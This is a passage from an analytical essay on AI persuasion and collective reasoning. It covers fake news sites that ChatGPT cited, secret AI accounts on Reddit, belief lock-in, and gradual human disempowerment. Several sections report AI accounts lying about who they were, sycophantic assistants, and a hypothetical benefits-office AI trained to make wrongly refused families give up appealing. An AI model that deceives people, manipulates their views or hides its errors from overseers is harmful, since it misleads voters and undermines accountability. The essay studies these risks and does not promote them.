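Other efforts relied on disguise. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (NPR, 2026) describes 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified, most of which promoted Democrats. Ten posed as local news outlets, each supporting one candidate in a competitive House race. One of these, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the Michigan Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, the top of its answer credited McCann with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Beacon.

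NPR couldn't establish who ran the sites. The campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement, as did one of the candidates the sites promoted. McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, so the deception was about who was saying so. Readers who visit the Beacon might notice that it covers only one politician, but voters who read a summary in ChatGPT see little more than a newspaper's name.

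The sites fooled some assistants more easily than others. The reporter, Huo Jingnan, found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. This matters for the theory of competition, because a company that filters out such sites offers something its rivals lack. But users can choose on that basis only if they know about the difference, and ChatGPT's answer gave no hint that anything was wrong.

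Jordan Haines's organisation helps progressive candidates track what chatbots say about them. In 2025 Haines's team found that comments on Reddit appeared in chatbots' answers the next day. By 2026, Haines told Reuters, the models had become "pretty savvy" at telling reputable information from the rest. But leading chatbots still gave wrong, incomplete or outdated answers to more than a quarter of basic questions about the midterms, according to a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, cited in the Hindustan Times.

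### Covert persuasion on Reddit and abroad

Researchers in Zurich tested AI persuasion by secretly running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They abandoned the study after a public backlash. According to Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, the accounts used GPT-4o and seem to have been more persuasive than 98 per cent of real users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o had written for similar posts, the model ranked above about 78 per cent of people.

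The AI accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this makes the study unethical but more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow a university's rules either.

Nobody paid the forum's users to take part, so one common objection to the laboratory studies doesn't apply to this result. The objection about attention still applies, since people go to that forum to hear arguments against their views. A rank of 98 per cent also compares AI only with other commenters, many of whom may rarely persuade anyone, and doesn't show how often AI succeeded. Linch still judges that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between a typical person's and a typical professional's. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more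 weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world.

Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, from 2024, which covered five operations that had used its models. OpenAI rated each operation's spread on a six-point scale, and none scored above 2. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

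These operators could produce plenty of messages but couldn't find an audience, which fits Simon's point about attention. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and a successful one might be harder to catch.

### What the lack of visible effects shows

Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli argued that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. His main evidence was the election result. He reasoned that if AI campaigning changed minds, there should have been a late swing towards the side that used it most, and polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans had paid for most of the AI advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

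This is reasonable evidence against a large effect from the advertisements, but very weak evidence about conversations. Republicans spent mostly on video, and polls can miss by several points for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as which voters agree to answer. An average shift of 0.15 points from AI texting would be less than a twentieth of the polling error.

Even a careful experiment would struggle to find a shift that small. Suppose researchers texted a random half of a group of voters and compared how the two halves voted in a close race. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d, at the usual standard of statistical significance, they would need about

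n = 0.5 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each half. For a difference of 3 percentage points (d = 0.03), that is about 4,400. For 0.15 points it is about 1.7 million. So the absence of any visible effect in 2026 makes it unlikely that AI moved elections by several points, but it is what one would expect to see whether the true effect of the texting was 0.15 points or zero.

Election results are also a poor measure of the damage that a race to the bottom would do. When the gains of two rival chatbots cancel, as in the tram referendum, the result doesn't show whether the chatbots left voters with false beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to ask voters factual questions before and after the campaign, and compare people who had talked to a chatbot with similar people who hadn't.

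Such a comparison is difficult with assistants because people choose whether and what to ask, and those who ask about politics probably differ from those who don't. The companies are better placed than outside researchers to make it. OpenAI, for example, could use the kind of A/B test that helped it choose between versions of GPT-4o to find out which version leaves people with more accurate beliefs about the candidates.

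## How effects on individuals could weaken collective reasoning

If the two tram campaigns' chatbots mislead the same number of voters in opposite directions, the result of the vote doesn't change. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* mentions this as one reason why AI might have little effect on public opinion. Anyone who thinks that small effects on individuals add up to worse collective reasoning therefore has to explain why the errors wouldn't cancel out.

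Errors that cancel out can still do some harm. If half the voters expect a fare that is a pound too low and half expect one that is a pound too high, every voter is wrong even though the average guess is right. The two halves will also struggle to agree on how to pay for the line. But the damage is greater when most people make the same mistake, or when people lose the means to find their mistakes.

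### Many people, one mistake

Groups can be far more accurate than their members. Suppose each of 1,001 voters judges independently and has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two tram plans. The majority will pick the better plan about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the voters all follow one adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 55 per cent of the time. Each voter is still as reliable as before, so testing voters one at a time would not reveal the problem.

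Most real cases fall in between. When people estimate a number, such as the cost of the line, the overlap between their errors can be expressed as a correlation, r. The average of N people's estimates is then about as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent people. With 1,000 people and an r of 0.1, that is only about ten. An assistant could therefore make every individual more accurate and the group less so. If it halved the size of everyone's errors but raised r from 0 to 0.1, the typical error of the group's average would become five times larger. In practice r was never zero, because people who read the same newspaper already share mistakes, so what matters is how much AI adds to the overlap.

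There is good evidence that AI makes people's output more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites one experiment in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the whole collection less varied, and another in which people who brainstormed with AI produced more similar ideas. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research from several fields and concludes that language models reinforce dominant styles of writing and reasoning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, so using several models may not help much. A voter who checks one chatbot against another, for example, may get little independent advice from the second.

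Most of this research concerns writing and ideas, though. People who write similarly may still vote differently, and none of these studies shows that AI has made a country's political opinions more uniform.

### Messages that spread

Shared mistakes can also arise because people pass some messages on more than others. Suppose 90 per cent of the messages about trams are accurate, and in each round of sharing people pass on the inaccurate ones 5 per cent more often. Accurate messages start out 9 times as common, and each round divides that ratio by 1.05. Since 1.05⁴⁵ is about 9, the two kinds are equally common after about 45 rounds. The table shows how the result depends on the size and direction of the advantage. All the numbers are illustrative.

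| Which messages spread better | Advantage per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 10% | Equal after about 23 rounds |
| Inaccurate | 5% | Equal after about 45 rounds |
| Inaccurate | 1% | Equal after about 221 rounds |
| Accurate | 5% | Inaccurate share falls from 10% to about 1% after 45 rounds |

Forty-five rounds take about six weeks if each takes a day, and less than two days if each takes an hour. Forethought expects AI to speed up this process, because AI systems can produce and pass on content much faster than people. Ideas with an advantage would then displace others sooner, whether that advantage comes from grabbing attention or from being true.

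Fact-checking can also reverse the result. If fact-checkers remove 5 per cent of inaccurate messages in each round, the ratio of inaccurate to accurate messages is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, each round, so it slowly falls. If AI then doubles the number of messages without making them more attractive, and fact-checkers can handle only as many as before, they remove just 2.5 per cent of the inaccurate ones. The factor rises to about 1.024, and inaccurate messages catch up with accurate ones after about 94 rounds.

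The example assumes that the advantage never changes, but jokes grow stale and people become wary of claims that have embarrassed them. The real advantage is also unknown. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) reports that AI-generated misinformation on X was significantly more likely to go viral than other misinformation, and that it was more entertaining, less believable and less harmful. This fits the idea that people share what entertains them, but the paper compared two kinds of misinformation, so it can't show whether false messages spread better than true ones.

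### Fewer and stronger ideologies

Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk applies similar reasoning to ideologies, which compete for followers somewhat as species compete for territory. Kokotajlo expects ideologies to use AI persuasion to win converts and keep followers loyal. The balance between ideologies might not change if all had equally good tools, but larger ones have more money and data to build better tools, and the tools improve with use. Central control of the tools would also keep ideologies from splitting. Kokotajlo therefore predicts a rapid shift to fewer, more powerful ideologies, and warns that conflict between them could suppress science and make compromise harder just when societies face new problems.

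Kokotajlo thought it improbable that truth would prevail if every side had software that made its best case. Search engines and Wikipedia had helped people find the truth, but Kokotajlo's impression, which was not based on measurement, was that collective reasoning had still become worse over the previous decade. Kokotajlo was also unsure how much the subject mattered, and gave a 5 per cent chance that it was more important than the problem of making AI share human goals.

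The prediction depends heavily on unequal access. So far, small movements can prompt a chatbot as well as large ones can, though few have the data to train a specialised persuader. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the challenges of very rapid AI progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe another way false ideologies could gain ground. Practical consequences have always put some limit on false beliefs, because a farmer with wrong ideas about crops goes hungry. If AI does most of the work, people could hold more false beliefs without suffering for them, while AI searched for the versions of those beliefs that spread best.

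No direct evidence supports any of this yet. A good test would be whether movements that adopt AI persuasion early grow faster and split less often than similar movements that don't.

### More arguments than anyone can check

The philosopher Ari Deller's warning about undercutting defeat, in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, depends on how many bad arguments AI produces. *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna, 2026), a reply by another philosopher, describes how these could become common. Companies can train AI to persuade because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them. Training for truth is harder because people often can't tell whether a conclusion is true, especially on subjects they don't know well. AI then produces so many convincing arguments with false conclusions or poor reasons that they make up a large share of all convincing arguments.

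Deller compares this to a heat-conduction test that jewellers used to distinguish diamonds from fakes. It worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, a stone that passes the test. McKenna accepts the comparison but thinks it supports a different conclusion. The test failed because moissanite became so common, not because it passed especially well. AI could likewise ruin the value of argument without being more persuasive than a good human writer, by producing convincing arguments for every side at almost no cost.

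Quantity alone could lower the share of convincing arguments that are sound, as another example with invented numbers shows. A resident might come across 20 convincing arguments about the tram line, 16 of them sound. AI then adds 180 more, half concluding that the line will pay for itself and half that it won't. One side must be wrong, so at most 90 of the new arguments are sound. The share that is sound falls from 80 per cent to at most 53 per cent (106 out of 200).

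McKenna adds that human intellectuals also produce clever arguments for incompatible conclusions, yet people can still learn from them. This is manageable because good arguments take humans a long time to write. In an earlier paper, *Sophistry on steroids?* (2026), McKenna worried that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments".

The weak point in McKenna's version is that people read what editors, friends and search engines show them, not a random sample of everything ever written. A large volume of arguments can change minds only if it gets past those filters.

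The volume of AI-generated text online is growing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages and, after correcting for AI detectors' errors, estimated that about 24 per cent of the pages web crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. AI text was most common on sites that other sites rarely link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, where it appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages, compared with 11.6 per cent on the most prominent sites.

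This pattern suggests that the usual filters still keep people from seeing much of it. But an assistant that searches the web may read obscure pages on a user's behalf, as ChatGPT did when it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. Most of these pages may be harmless anyway, like a roofing contractor's price list that AI has tidied up.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked directly for a loss of accuracy. They sampled English-language websites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025, and estimated that by the end of that period about 35 per cent of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. (This figure is higher than the 24 per cent because it counts only new sites.) Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher rate of false statements. AI-written sites were 33 per cent more similar in meaning to one another than other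 sites were, and considerably more cheerful in tone.

That is the best population-level evidence on accuracy so far, and it counts against the idea that AI has flooded the web with falsehoods. But it can't rule out a modest decline in accuracy, because Dolezal and colleagues compared only 33 monthly samples, and with so few, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.34 to be distinguishable from chance. They also measured what websites published, whereas the inaccurate claims in the persuasion experiments were made in private conversations.

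*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) describes more than 150,000 posts on X with images or videos that users had corrected through Community Notes. Users were at first slower to report AI-generated items, but agreed more about them once someone had identified them. People who check posts can evidently still recognise AI-generated material, though delays in reporting give it time to spread. Nobody has yet shown that AI has overwhelmed a country's capacity to check facts.

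### Rejecting good arguments with the bad

People might respond by becoming harder to persuade. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "stubbornness against persuasion", and it could do as much harm as gullibility. If people know that AI can argue skilfully for anything, they may dismiss its good advice along with the bad. Society might then ignore important discoveries when it most needs to act on them. Deller sees the same danger if people's natural caution becomes so strict that they reject all of AI's arguments.

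Refusing to listen can be reasonable for an individual. Suppose that accepting an unsound argument does twice as much harm as accepting a sound one does good. Listening then does more good than harm on average only if more than two-thirds of convincing arguments are sound. In the tram example, a resident should listen when 80 per cent are sound but stop when the share falls to 53 per cent, even though most of the arguments may still be sound.

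The resident's caution is also an externality, because it makes it harder for true news to reach everyone else. An engineer who discovers that the bridge on the route can't carry a tram has to persuade voters who no longer listen to anyone. A commenter on Forethought's essay pointed out that fakes can do this damage without fooling anybody, because once people realize that it is hard to tell what is real, they may retreat into loyalty to their own group.

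*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the extreme form "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people give up looking for the truth because checking has become too hard. It notes that trust in fact-checking organisations has fallen, but the decline could easily have political causes.

Dolezal and colleagues found one sign that people can become more distrustful than the facts warrant. About three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed thought they were coming across false information more often as AI content spread, but the study detected no such increase on the web. Those who rarely used AI worried more than regular users about its effects on the internet in general. However, people who report worry in a survey don't necessarily reject true claims. In laboratory studies, people have mostly been too trusting, hardly suspecting persuaders who told them falsehoods and following an AI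 that was always wrong. There is no population-level evidence yet that AI has made people reject sound arguments.

### Closed circles

Someone who distrusts the wider world might rely instead on one assistant that seems to share their outlook. Forethought imagines people who get nearly all their information through the AI systems they talk to. Social media users today still see opposing views, even if they only get angry at them, but an assistant that writes every summary could leave those views out. Deller adds that persuasive AI would make motivated reasoning easier, because people would no longer have to come up with their own justifications for what they want to believe. A sycophantic assistant would supply them without being asked.

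Such circles could affect institutions that never chose to join them. In one of Forethought's sketches, employees of the same organisation belong to similar circles at home. They arrive at work with the same distorted picture, so nobody challenges it in meetings, even though the organisation has banned nothing and adopted no harmful tool.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI shifted the opinions of like-minded groups more than those of mixed groups. Models that tailored their replies to a person's profile had the most effect, and neutral models had the least. One suggested explanation for the larger shift in like-minded groups is that even a neutral AI brings something new to a group where everybody agrees. If so, AI could broaden a like-minded group's views as well as reinforce them, depending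 on what it says.

Research on social media also gives reason not to assume the worst. After years of study, systematic reviews have not settled whether recommendation algorithms create echo chambers. Yang and colleagues judge that AI already makes people's ideas more alike, but say only that people might split into separate information worlds. Both could happen at once if people came to write and reason in the same way while an agreeable assistant confirmed each person's politics. No population-level study has shown that AI assistants are closing people off from one another.

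### Leaving the judgement to AI

A resident who asks an assistant to collect the evidence on tram costs, and then weighs it, still forms their own belief, while one who asks what to think and adopts the answer lets the assistant form it for them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes this distinction and argues that people who adopt beliefs from an assistant may lose the habit of forming and revising beliefs for reasons they recognise as their own. The risk is greater when the assistant's answer arrives automatically, because people then have no natural moment to question it.

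This may benefit the individual. Ordinary assistants made people's answers more accurate in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions, and most people already trust doctors on matters they can't judge. But it harms the group. A resident who walks the route may notice that the tram would block a school entrance, a problem no document mentions. If residents ask an assistant instead, the city loses that observation, and any mistake in the assistant's answer reaches everyone at once.

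Dependence might also weaken people's ability to reason without help. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, discusses a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Frequent users also handed more of their thinking to the tools, which accounted for part of the link. But Gerlich surveyed people only once, so people who were already weaker at critical thinking may have used AI more. The study also relied on people's own reports of how much they used AI. The claim that AI is weakening a population's judgement is plausible but unproven. Establishing a decline would require a study that follows people over years or randomly assigns them to use AI or not.

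### AI output as training data

AI text on the web, and what users type to chatbots, can become material for training the next models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could make a whole population confident of something false. It works through double counting:

1. Residents tell an assistant what they believe about the tram line.
2. The company trains the assistant on what users say, so it learns their beliefs.
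3. The assistant repeats those beliefs to the residents, who take them for independent evidence and become surer.
4. The assistant learns from the residents' new confidence, and the cycle repeats.

In their mathematical model, each person also makes their own noisy observations of the truth. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. If

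(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the loop amplifies itself, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer despite all the evidence still coming in. Below that threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, the group gets stuck if both weights are above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues describe as a fairly weak condition.

The condition is much harder to meet if the AI gives each user less weight as the number of users grows. Suppose it divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1). The condition then becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users must trust the AI's stated beliefs more than their own. Some people may do that on technical subjects, but probably fewer do on questions they know from experience. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge that AI gets from sources other than people.

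Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an AI authority about topics such as population decline. The authority had information only about the agents' own beliefs, but the agents treated it as an expert. On all four topics, the agents' opinions varied at first but ended up clustered near one extreme. The agents received no outside evidence that could have corrected them, so the result shows what the loop can do without such correction.

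The researchers looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of more than 800,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. On their main measure, variety took a downward turn after each of the three model updates they could study. Over the whole period, it fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the losses were statistically significant.

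This evidence is suggestive, and it is unusual because it comes from real use. But Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. An update may have changed what people used the chatbot for without changing what they believed. AI companies could find out by keeping randomly chosen users on an older model for longer.

Visokay and colleagues' figures show that AI-written text, which could feed such a loop, is accumulating on the web, a main source of training text. Dolezal and colleagues expect future models to absorb text that is less varied in meaning. However, companies mostly use other data for the later stages of training, and they can leave out pages they suspect AI wrote. Nobody has traced a false belief from one model, through the public, into the next model.

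### Whether the damage corrects itself

The mechanisms could strengthen one another. When there are too many arguments to check, people may rely more on an assistant, which makes their mistakes more alike and leaves fewer people able to spot them. The total effect depends on how strong this feedback is. Suppose each loss of 1 point in a society's ability to check claims causes a further loss of k points, where k is a number nobody has measured. If k is 0.5, an initial loss of 1 point grows to 2 points in all (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If k is 0.9, the total is 10 points, and if k is 1 or more, the loss continues until something else stops it.

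Forethought thinks strong feedback loops are fairly likely, and that they could make people's reasoning either better or worse. People who reason well can recognise better tools and information, which help them reason better still, as happened in the Scientific Revolution. Bad reasoning can also reinforce itself, because it makes it harder for people to recognise what would help them. Cults, for instance, often make members cut off friends and relatives who question the group. Early AI systems could also shape what users expect, so those who have never had a frank assistant may not ask for one.

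Other forces pull collective reasoning back towards the middle. Distorting the truth has always needed willing helpers, and it provokes opposition. People who notice that they can't trust their sources look for better ones. People can also only be so wrong, because they run into facts that contradict their beliefs and foreigners keep reporting what they see. Forethought fears that AI will weaken these forces by replacing the helpers and by changing the information environment faster than people and institutions can adapt. In the selection example, a city that needs six weeks to organise a response acts just in time if each round of sharing takes a day, but far too late if each round takes an hour.

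Finnveden's *Project ideas* makes a similar point about the worst case, in which people may have lost the judgement they need to switch to something better. For example, a resident whose assistant has misled them for years would probably ask that assistant whether to replace it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful and expect AI to improve reasoning overall. They note that AI could check facts and forecast events, and they assume that people in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models. The evidence on ratings and persuasion supports that assumption only where users can find out that a model has misled them.

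## How weaker reasoning could cost people control

The last of the six claims is that worse reasoning makes people lose control over the institutions that shape their lives. Nobody has measured this effect, so the case for it rests mostly on arguments about how societies correct their mistakes. Voters can remove a government, customers can switch suppliers, and people with a grievance can sue or protest. These remedies work only if enough people notice a harm, roughly agree on its cause and act together.

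### A benefits office that seems to improve

Suppose the city that voted on the tram line later lets an AI system run its housing benefit office. The human staff used to refuse 4,000 claims a year, 500 of them wrongly. Sixty per cent of those families appealed and won, so the city recorded 300 errors. The AI also refuses 4,000 a year, but 800 of them wrongly. It explains each refusal sympathetically and answers questions at any hour, and only 30 per cent of the 800 families appeal and win. The city now records 240 errors, and the council announces that the service has improved.

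Nobody in this invented example intended to deceive anyone. Appeals are expensive, so the city pays the supplier a bonus for reducing them, and training the system towards that goal favours explanations that make people willing to give up. Each family knows only about its own refusal and can't tell whether the office makes 500 mistakes a year or 800.

If rumours spread anyway, residents may disagree about the cause. Some will blame the AI, some will blame budget cuts, and others will assume the complaints come from people who never qualified. The forum post *beware epistemic collapse* predicts that some people will accept whatever AI tells them, others will reject all of it, and most will swing between the two. A lawsuit would face a different problem, because a judge has to establish why the system refused a claim. A chapter in the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*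 (2026) warns that AI can make public decisions harder to understand, question and hold accountable.

An audit would expose the failure quickly. If inspectors rechecked 400 randomly chosen refusals, they would find about 80 mistakes, compared with about 50 under the human staff, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But someone first has to doubt the official figures enough to pay for the audit.

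Modest losses at each stage can add up to a long delay. Let n be the chance that people notice a particular failure in a given year, a the chance that they then agree on its cause, and c the chance that they then organise a response. The average wait for a correction is

1 / (n × a × c) years.

If all three chances are 0.8, the wait for a correction is about two years. If all three fall to 0.4, it is almost 16 years. A city that made four such mistakes a year would go from about 8 uncorrected mistakes at a time to more than 60. In reality the chances change, because people are more likely to notice a failure as it gets worse. Small harms spread over many people would probably last longest.

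### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues describe elections, strikes and boycotts as explicit ways of keeping institutions in line with what people want. They argue that institutions are also kept in line implicitly, because they need people to function, and that this may matter more. Governments need workers to tax, officials to apply the rules, and soldiers and police, who could refuse an order. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

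A clerk in the benefits office who thought it was cruel to refuse a claim could bend a rule, tell a journalist or resign. If the AI just follows its instructions, the city loses that protection, even though nobody voted to remove it.

Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics. The autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan instead invested in education and the rule of law, and Kulveit and colleagues think this contributed substantially to both countries becoming democracies two generations later. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government might come to resemble that of an oil state.

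Culture has depended on people too, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out when their communities failed. If AI systems write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful one could keep spreading without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

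Losing control in one area can speed up its loss in another. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so such influence can delay a correction for a long time without preventing it. Attempts at repair can also move the problem elsewhere. People whom AI has put out of work come to depend on the state if it supports them, and a state that protects people from harmful AI content gains power over what they can read. Giving voters more direct power would make the state more responsive, but also more exposed to whatever is shaping voters' opinions.

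Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. Neither requires AI to disobey. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with Wilbin that humans could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its operators told it to.

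### What persuasion adds

Most of that argument would hold even without persuasive AI. If AI did nearly all the work, including staffing the ministries and guarding the borders, even a very well-informed public would have lost much of its leverage. A badly misinformed public keeps some leverage as long as employers still need its work, because workers can strike over low pay even if they are wrong about its cause.

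Persuasion probably matters most during the transition, while governments and companies still depend on people. During this period, voters can demand a share of AI profits, human officers in the army or the right to appeal to a person. Those demands will be much harder to enforce later. If rival campaigns and agreeable AI assistants have left voters unable to tell which safeguards matter, voters may miss the chance to insist on them.

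Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, describe how people could lose control without AI replacing anyone. Before workers compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with people who use AI assistants. Those people may produce more while letting the assistant's judgements replace their own. If they win most of the jobs and contracts, important work could drift away from what people value even though humans still hold the jobs.

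But Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* argues that institutions' own use of AI may damage democracy more than AI persuasion does, and that elected leaders who break the rules with the support of business and media elites are a threat unrelated to persuasive AI. The benefits office example partly supports this view, because its troubles began when the council handed over the decisions, though the persuasive letters made the damage harder to see.

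It is also uncertain how well society can correct itself today. According to the forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues' framework depends on society being aligned closely enough with people's interests to correct itself. If society is already worse at this than the framework assumes, AI would have less to destroy, but people would also be less able to resist it.

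### Who would hold the power

A race between persuaders could benefit the companies that supply AI to every side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich campaigns, corporations and governments might gain influence by getting the best AI first. They add that even if both sides can use the same system, its supplier can favor one side by deciding which positions the system will argue for.

Suppose both tram campaigns rent the same model, and every voter talks to both campaigns' chatbots. The model moves opinion 13 points towards Yes when it argues for the line, but only 11 points towards No when it argues against. If the effects simply subtract, opinion shifts 2 points towards Yes, perhaps enough to decide a tied race. The No campaign would struggle to prove that the model argued less persuasively for its side, because detecting such a small gap takes an experiment with thousands of people.

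Suppliers already make choices of this kind, sometimes for good reasons. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories that researchers told it to promote. Suppliers also affect how much of what voters hear is true. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so.

AI companies' power is limited as long as a campaign can switch to another company or run an open model on its own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that persuasive AI could spread influence more widely by helping small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. It could also leave citizens better informed, if its claims are accurate and people can absorb them. The fair comparison is with the persuasion AI would replace, much of which is already selective or misleading.

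*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that most people could lose power but expects a small elite to keep it. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would want truthful advice and could afford it. They are also few enough to strike a deal if competition threatened them all. The critique's guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI systems faithfully serve human interests, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

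Kulveit replied that formal power doesn't always bring real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the money is collected or spent. The head of a large organisation often serves the organisation more than they control it. An AI system built for a ministry would serve the ministry, and the minister might end up approving decisions that nobody had really made.

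Another reader objected that British kings did not lose power without noticing. Charles I was beheaded and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline. But the same reader thought persuasion had played a part, because aristocrats read commoners who argued for limits on royal power, and some were convinced. The court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because few writers on its own side were as witty. AI could end that shortage by giving every side an entertaining advocate. The reader found this hopeful, since people could then choose the content that served them.

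The critique also describes a scenario in which leaders are as misled as the public by the time a disaster approaches. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies stop offering franker models. Executives would be embarrassed to admit this, so they convince themselves that their products are honest. Governments want AI that justifies their race with rival countries. A few people still use truthful systems, but everyone else hears their warnings as attacks.

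The critique found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be accurate where users can check it, and that accuracy may carry over to subjects they can't check. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 gives some support to both sides, since OpenAI released it despite its staff's doubts but withdrew it within days when users complained. OpenAI might not have withdrawn an update with a slant that users couldn't recognise.

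The two outcomes differ in how easily people could regain control. An elite that understood the situation could decide to share power again, or others could force it to. If everyone were misled, nobody would know what needed fixing.

### Votes, property and the cost of being wrong

One of the critique's main objections is that people would lose their wages but not their property. Humans own the companies and the computers, AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. According to the critique, this would leave wealth very unevenly distributed, but humans as a whole would stay in charge.

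Kulveit and a co-author answered that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but a pensioner without a pension may go hungry. If most people lived off shares or state payments, they would depend more on government and would need their votes to protect them, so the quality of their judgement as voters would matter more.

Bad outcomes might also discourage false beliefs. According to the critique, people whom AI exploits will do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. Kulveit offered Elon Musk as a counterexample. Musk is the world's richest person, yet Kulveit said his views respond to anonymous accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for small payments. The critique's author replied that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence.

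Neither side can settle this by pointing to one unusual person. The answer seems to depend on who a mistake harms, and how soon. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a leaking roof will soon find that it still leaks. But a voter who wrongly believes that the benefits office works well loses nothing unless they need housing benefit themselves, and the families harmed by that mistake are too few to outvote the people who make it.

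Past alarms about new media also give some grounds for calm. Kulveit and colleagues note that people gradually learned to deal with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, but they worry that AI will produce subtler versions of these problems faster than people can learn to handle them. The printing press is a mixed precedent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes it as a condition for the mass spread of Reformation ideas and a plausible contributor to Europe's later religious wars, including the Thirty Years' War. Europe adapted to printing and gained enormously from it, but the adjustment took many lifetimes.

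### Handing over decisions by choice

People often hand over decisions without losing control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but is just as empowered with GPS. The critique goes further, arguing that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a better-motivated AI could be a grave mistake.

Kulveit replied by asking whose interests the government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, human leaders would become rubber stamps, and if it served the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship.

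People may lose control even to a system that only advises them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines how this can happen when the system's influence over them isn't fixed in advance. A councillor who checks the AI's first twenty recommendations and finds them all sound will probably not check the next two hundred. This is sensible as long as the system stays reliable, but it gives the AI more influence over the council without any formal decision.

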